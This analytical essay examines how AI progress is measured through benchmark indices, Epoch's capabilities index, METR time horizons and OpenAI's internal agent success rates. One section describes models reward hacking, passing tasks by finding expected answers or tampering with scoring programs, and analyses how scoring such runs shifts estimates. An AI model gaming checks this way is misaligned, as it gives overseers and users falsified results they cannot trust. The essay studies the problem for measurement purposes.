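Budgets can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, lists Astra at 43 on its lowest effort setting and 57 on its highest. That 14-point spread is more than twice Astra's 6-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models on their highest setting (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even then their budgets differed, since Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol. Astra also got the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, but it cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63, so a bigger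 budget can't explain the tie.

On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Longer runs therefore can't explain Astra's higher score. But the times come from OpenAI's own simulations, and a faster run may still cost more if the model is more expensive.

A benchmark's questions can also change. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of which are the research-level problems in Tier 4. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems then in Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

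The 5% and the 97.6% are therefore scores on different tests. The drop from 50 problems to 43 hardly matters, because 5% of 50 is two or three problems, or at most 7% of 43. Corrections to the answers could matter more, since some of a model's correct answers in 2025 may have been marked wrong. Neither change could raise 5% to anything near 97.6%, so the improvement is real, but the two scores aren't comparable enough to calculate a precise rate.

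With only 43 problems, each is worth 2.3 points, and a model that solves half of them has a 95% interval of about 15 points either way, so small differences in score mean little. To compare two models on the same test, it helps to look at the problems that only one of them solved, because those that both solved or both failed don't separate them.

SWE-bench Verified has the most serious faults of the three. It has 500 SWE-bench tasks, and automatic tests check whether each bug fix works. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct fixes could score as low as 84%. In the half-yearly example above, scores of 74%, 89% and 96% would become 62%, 74% and 80% if a model always failed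 those tasks. Readers might then blame the models for a plateau caused by the faulty tests.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which is known as contamination. A model that remembers the original fix can pass even a faulty test by writing the exact code the test expects. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so correcting for both requires checking the tasks one by one. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it competes on this test, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

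### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

No single benchmark covers both GPT-4 and the models of 2026 well. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the item-response models that examiners use to compare people who sat different exams:

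$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. When they are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are closer to one another in difficulty. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a percentage, so a steady rise in $C_m$ produces the same curve as in the half-yearly example.

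Models that took more than one test let us compare the difficulty of the benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model's capability is then 2 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 1 unit below that of the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units harder. If a second model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, it is 1 unit more capable than the first, and the formula predicts that it would score about 95% on the easy test.

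Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI says that the current index draws on 41 benchmarks and that Google DeepMind funded the original paper.

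The formula doesn't determine the scale. Its predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes two scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Epoch refits the whole model as new results arrive, so old scores can change. In its analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Scores far from the two fixed points are also less certain, and GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. Anyone comparing two models should take both scores from the same edition and check their intervals.

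### What an index point means

On any one benchmark, a 10-point rise in the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever the rise starts, but equal rises aren't necessarily equally useful. A company might hand over a job only when a model succeeds 95% of the time. In the half-yearly example, the log-odds rise by the same amount in the first and last years, but the model becomes useful to that company only in the last year, when its success rate goes from 74% to 96%. The first year's rise, from 5% to 28%, leaves it well short of the threshold.

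Linear growth on the ECI can accompany exponential growth in another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon that METR measures. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year would mean that the time horizon grows about eightfold each year.

The index also simplifies by reducing every model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained on average about 71% of the variation between models. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. A different mix of tests would therefore rank the developers differently. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's own version of the index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of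 Epoch's.

All these versions depend on tasks that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this selects for clear-cut tasks over messy real work. If models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, as their training would suggest, the index overstates how fast they improve at everything else. Developers can also tune models for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case those models are further behind closed models than their scores suggest.

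### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores from that period, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The record score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

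These estimates are quite uncertain, with 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come anytime between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch also used two standard criteria that penalise the extra line. Across 2,000 resampled datasets, two lines still scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other.

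Ho and colleagues found a similar break, with a 1.95-fold speed-up. But when they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later results. It found acceleration in three of four measures, namely the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

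These three measures are not independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some tests, including FrontierMath, and all three are weighted towards programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration. But the result fits the idea that the speed-up was strongest on the kinds of task that developers used for reinforcement learning.

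GPT-4 also complicates estimates of the rate before the acceleration. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 begins with a year of almost no progress. In Epoch's longer series, Google's GLaM scored 109 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 fifteen months later, a rise of about 13 points a year. GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, so the true rate could have been as low as 8 or as high as 29. Still, the slow period before 2024 may have been a fast year followed by a nearly flat one, in which case part of the acceleration was other developers catching up with GPT-4 and passing it.

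### The rate since then

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The 6-point rate is lower than the earlier figure of 8.3, partly because this series starts with GPT-4 and excludes the rapid progress before it.

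Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with 150, and Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days later. The slope is

$$\frac{167 - 150}{392/365.25} \approx 15.8 \text{ points a year.}$$

Other starting points give other answers. The table uses Epoch's September scores for the starting models and always ends with Astra.

| Starting model | Release | ECI | Average rise to Astra, points per year |
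|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 16.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 19.2 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same score, so the difference between 11.7 and 16.1 depends entirely on whether the year of GPT-4's lead is included. The last row covers only 86 days, so a one-point error in Astra's score would change the rate in that row by more than four points a year.

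The end date matters just as much. From late April to the end of August 2026, the record rose by less than one point. Someone measuring the slope from GPT-5 to the end of August would have found 11.7 points a year and might have announced a slowdown. Astra's release a few days later raised the figure to 15.8. Because records come in jumps, a slope is too high if it ends on the day of a jump and too low if it ends just before one. A line fitted through all the records, like Epoch's, is less sensitive to the end date.

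### Has the pace risen again?

Epoch AI fitted its line before Astra came out, so Astra's score is a simple test of the trend. Extended to 3 September, the line predicts a record of 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's 167 is 1.7 points above the line, which is about six weeks of progress and well within the interval. The record also rose at similar average rates before and after GPT-5, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 and by 15.8 from GPT-5 to Astra.

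Artificial Analysis's index allows a rough comparison of the releases since. Claude Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, tied with it at 53. In late September Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, which would be a large gain in under three weeks if the scores are comparable. They may not be, because Artificial Analysis has also listed Astra at 57, probably on a different version of the index, and the gain over that score is one point. A single release is weak evidence of a trend in any case, as Todd noted in the spring about Anthropic's Mythos, then unreleased, which looked well ahead of trend on Anthropic's own index.

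Public models have therefore improved faster since 2024 than in the two years before, at least on tests like these. The scores up to Astra don't show a second acceleration, though they are stronger evidence against a large one than a small one. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year when GPT-5 came out, the record would have reached about 180 by September. If it had risen from 14 to 17, the record would have reached about 168, one point more than Astra scored. Each frontier model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so it would take more releases to tell a modest acceleration or slowdown from no change.

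## Reading the length of tasks that AI completes

METR measures models in hours of human work, because index points are hard to relate to real jobs. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, people know roughly what kind of task it can now do. The scale also has no upper limit where scores bunch together. But METR needs longer and longer tasks to keep using the scale, and in 2026 it began to run out of them.

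### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

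To test a model, METR first tries it on a small practice set to find a harness that suits it. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, within a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. The curve is the same kind as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

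The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. You also can't add short tasks together to make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

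An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job. METR's contractors were new to each task, so their eight hours are more like a new hire's than those of an employee who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons are far shorter on real research tasks.

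### How reliable a model is on shorter tasks

A success rate of 50% is too low for many uses, so it matters how quickly a model becomes dependable as tasks get shorter. Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of ruining a task in every minute of it, measured in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive element with a half-life of $h$:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

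Under this model, the chance of success is 80% when $t = h \log_2 1.25$, or about $0.32h$, so the 50% horizon determines the 80% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit Ord's model of a constant failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first results for it. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest on record at the time, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from the same 50% horizon. A curve of METR's type through the two measured points has a $\beta$ of about 0.58, and the table compares this curve with a constant failure rate.

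| Chance of success | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length on the curve through METR's two points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 20% | 11 hours | 52 hours |

On the flatter curve, the model fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on very long ones. Someone who needs a 90% success rate could give it only tasks of seven minutes or less, although its headline horizon is almost five hours.

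The likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours and found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

Ord's model could still hold within each kind of task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at 41 minutes and to 50% at 3.2 hours, a ratio of 0.21 instead of the 0.32 that a single half-life would give. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes success decline more gradually with task length, even though the failure rate on each task is constant.

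This matters for anyone who plans to run a model again when it fails. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the variable third of tasks, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time and two succeed 58%, and more attempts can never raise the rate above 67%. The price per success calculated earlier from Ord's hourly costs is therefore too low for tasks that a model never completes, because that calculation treated attempts as independent.

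A flat curve also makes the horizon harder to measure. If chance raises the success rate near the 50% point from 50% to 57%, the horizon comes out about 62% too long on Opus 4.5's curve. On a curve as steep as the one in Ord's model between the 50% and 80% points, the same error would add only 26%. METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 1.8 to 21 hours. At the bottom of that range, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from METR's estimate of 27 minutes, so this one result doesn't refute the model.

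The choice of threshold also affects whether progress appears to be slowing. The Decoder notes that the 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models managed, so at the end of 2025 the 80% chart looked flat even though the 50% chart had a new record. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had grown quickly until OpenAI's o3 and then returned to an older, slower trend. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. Chance could explain the difference, because a strong model's 50% horizon depends on a small number of long tasks, while METR has many more tasks of around half an hour.

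### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The table shows the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the yearly growth each implies.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 196 days | 3.6x |
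| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10x | 89 days | 17x |

Anyone quoting "the METR trend" can therefore accurately cite growth rates between 3.6x and 17x a year. The later start dates give faster growth because the line bends upwards around 2024, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but they also leave fewer AI models to fit the trend to. Only 11 models in all have set records on the new suite, and METR gives no confidence interval for the rate since 2024.

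The two rates since 2019 match partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their old values in both fits. Among models released since 2023, the new suite lowered the estimates for older models, including two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%), and raised them for newer ones, including GPT-5 (by 55%) and Opus 4.5 (by 11%). METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models themselves had not changed.

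Modelling choices also affect the estimated horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate. That hardly affects the long trend but could change the ranking of two models released in the same season.

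*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) challenges the scale used to measure the trend. It reanalyses results for METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

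This could make progress appear to accelerate, because a model that improves at a constant pace would cross the flat stretch quickly and its horizon would rise sharply for a while. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-4o, released in 2024, was about 5, so the growth since 2024 includes most of that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was past it at 60 minutes.

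Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves out the flat stretch. Over the next nine months, task length doubled 2.4 times to reach Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or about once every 113 days. That is still much faster than once every 196 days. But Opus 4.5's interval on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the doubling time between 76 and 182 days even if the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is exact. Fithian's result probably explains some of the speed-up, but growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too uncertain to tell how much.

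### When the tasks ran out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the best models fail as well as tasks they complete. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. By April, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months before Opus 4.6.

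Many people took the jump as a sign of acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy these estimates are.

The intervals around each model's horizon overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two models. Part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models took the same ones, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise both horizons. But if a model passes nearly all the long tasks, its results provide almost no upper limit on its horizon, and comparing it with a weaker model doesn't provide one either.

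In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its task suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the frontier would reach 16 hours in April 2026 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and in October if it doubled every 196. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours by spring, which is slight evidence for the faster rate, although estimates near the suite's limit are the least certain.

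*METR Time Horizons* expected 2026 to show whether the recent pace would last. It put growth at about 10x a year, midway between two recent trends, and predicted a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of compute spending. The January suite could not test this prediction, because by November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5, the slow trend would have led to a time horizon of about 19 hours and the fast one to about 93 hours, both beyond the suite's limit.

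### Runs in which the model cheats

A model can pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR has to decide how to score such runs, and that decision affects the result more as models get better at finding loopholes.

An invented example shows how much the rule for scoring cheating can matter. Suppose that a model's success curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's and that, on 12-hour tasks, the model succeeds honestly in 50% of its runs, fails in 30% and cheats in 20%. If cheating counts as failure, its 50% horizon is 12 hours. If the cheating runs are left out, its success rate on these tasks is 62.5% and its horizon is about 29 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is about 50 hours. The scoring rule alone would then account for the difference between 12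 and 50 hours, which is about two doublings, or nine months of progress at the 131-day rate.

None of the rules measures ability accurately. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a forum analysis of what makes tasks hard for AI, notes that a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, in which case scoring the run as zero understates what it can do. Counting the run as a success can overstate the model's ability, since it may not have known how to solve the task. An employer who wants finished work would still choose the strict rule, because a falsified result is worthless to them.

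The rule can also distort the trend if newer models cheat more often than older ones. The strict rule would then make progress look slower than the growth in underlying ability, and the lenient rule would make it look faster. Results scored under different rules aren't comparable, so anyone adding a model to the METR trend needs to know how METR scored runs that involved cheating.

### Disputes about the tasks and the human times

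Nathan Witkin makes the harshest published criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people.

METR had already conceded much of the criticism of its tasks. Its original paper acknowledged that a program marks every task, which leaves little room for judgement, and that no task involves dealing with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or punish a single mistake. The paper also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' results drop substantially when all of their work is judged instead of only what a program can mark.

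Whether this undermines the trend depends on whether the gap between METR's tasks and real work is constant. Suppose an employee who knows the project needs a third of the time a contractor does. A 12-hour horizon then becomes a 4-hour one, which is about seven months behind if horizons double every 131 days, but it doubles just as fast. But if models are improving faster on checkable tasks than on messy ones, the gap grows, and the horizon for real work doubles more slowly than METR's figure. Witkin's objection is much stronger in that case, and METR's original suite can't rule that case out, because a program scores every task in it.

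The human times could be wrong in either direction. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts would take, because the contractors lacked context. But METR counts only successful attempts. If the people who gave up would have needed the longest, leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

For most of its longest tasks, METR has only estimates of how long they take people. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed runs on only five of the 31. If the estimates for the other 26 are all double the true length, horizons in that range are up to double their true length as well. This error would inflate the horizons of recent models but not those of older ones, which depend on short tasks that people actually completed, so it would make the trend look steeper than it is.

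Developers could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only about 14 tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, so each one counts for about 7 percentage points of the success rate in that range. Descriptions of these tasks are public, and most of the tasks are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy or generate training data of exactly this kind and lengthen its model's time horizon without improving the model as much at other work.

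METR's larger task suite reduces the uncertainty in its estimates but does not eliminate it. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also keeps some tasks private and requires companies that run a model for it to retain no data from those tasks. This prevents a developer from copying the tasks but not from training on similar ones.

Better evidence comes from METR's analysis of nine benchmarks in other fields, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The length of tasks that AI could complete differed greatly between benchmarks, but it grew at rates roughly similar to METR's original seven-month doubling. Training aimed at METR's own tasks is unlikely to have produced that pattern, so the long-run exponential trend is probably real. The finding gives less support to the faster growth since 2024, when one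 would expect targeted training to affect the results.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. It introduces a second index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. METR had little choice but to estimate many of the human times. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, one participant says that timing the original suite took researchers several years of combined work and is still incomplete, and expects the difficulty of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. Paying three engineers $120 an hour to do a 160-hour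 task would cost nearly $58,000, and some of them might fail. The same participant suggests training AI systems to judge how hard a task is, which would be cheaper but would make the measurement of AI progress depend partly on AI.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the longer suite still shows exponential growth on verifiable tasks. This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, at least for work a program can mark, but it isn't evidence of acceleration, because an exponential with a constant doubling time is steady progress on this scale. The article also gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. METR's original figure was seven months, and the four-month figure is for later models, so even a careful reader could mistake the effect of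 a later start date for faster progress.

METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to automated research because researchers have to judge which experiments are worth running. No program can quickly check that judgement, so it is hard to train models to make it with reinforcement learning.

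The same article describes large progress on evaluation design. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no design was useful, unless METR wouldn't use a borderline design. Either way, judging only whether models pass doesn't show how fast they improve before they pass.

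These ratings don't translate into hours either. Nobody knows whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" corresponds to one doubling or five, so we can't yet tell from them whether AI is improving as fast on judgement tasks as on coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

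## Comparing test results with real work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the result, but the jobs people give agents at work often lack both. Lee points out that colleagues may not even agree on whether a finished job is good. The obvious way to check METR's time horizons is therefore to measure how often agents succeed at real assignments. OpenAI now publishes estimates of that success rate for its own research staff.

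### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These tasks are whatever researchers happened to delegate, so they change from month to month, unlike the tasks in METR's suite.

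OpenAI described its method on 6 September in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need, and an AI agent judged whether each attempt had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November comparison uses an updated method, so the two reports don't form a single series.

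Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear, the reported rate is 46% (30 out of 65), but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The AI judge is another source of error. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

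The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in TechRadar and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures cover roughly August to October.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
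| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of these categories may overlap, and their tasks may differ in length, but the range is still wide. In log-odds, the gap between monitoring and inference code is about twice the improvement on either length of task between March and October. The differences also don't match the usual division between verifiable and unverifiable work. A program can check whether inference code runs and how fast it is, and both Dettmers and Together AI report agents writing excellent kernels. But a kernel is a small, separate program, while code for a company's inference system has to work with the rest of that system.

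### Is the improvement slow?

Log-odds are a better measure of the pace than percentage points. For tasks of two to four hours, the change is

$$\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.23}{0.77} \approx 1.0$$

and for tasks of four to eight hours it is about 1.3. The odds of success therefore rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, in seven months.

On the curve through METR's two points for Claude Opus 4.5, each doubling of the time horizon adds about 0.4 to the log-odds of success at any task length. Seven months of progress would add about 0.7 if the horizon doubled every 131 days, and about 1.0 if it doubled every 89 days. By this comparison, agents improved at least as fast on OpenAI's own work as on METR's tests.

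But researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that this choice may explain part of the rise. Suppose agents always succeed on 60% of easy assignments and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy assignments rose from 26% to 72%, overall success would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. That would be a large shift, but people do learn which tasks an agent does well.

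The bias could also go the other way, since people try harder assignments as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of past assignments.

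OpenAI's two bands also allow a rough estimate of a time horizon on real work. The next table is based on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the geometric midpoints of the two bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
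| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's trend since 2019 and its trend since 2023. At the rate in the last row, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Both results come from the same four success rates, and they differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less reliable, since they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. Quoting only one horizon can make the same data look like rapid progress or near-stagnation.

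### Naam's comparison with METR's scale

On 21 November, Naam used the 80% horizon to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into implied time horizons on METR's tasks, then compared these with the horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal work. For matched models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. He also compared both companies with the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, and got ratios of 111 and 114.

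Naam's Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October. Naam puts the frontier's 80% benchmark horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon on real work that he estimates from OpenAI's data and 177 times the one he estimates from Google's. The horizons on real work are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

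For matched models, the benchmark horizon is six to seven hours instead of 26.7, so the choice of comparison alone changes the ratio about fourfold. The matched figures are a fairer test of whether benchmarks overstate what a particular model can do.

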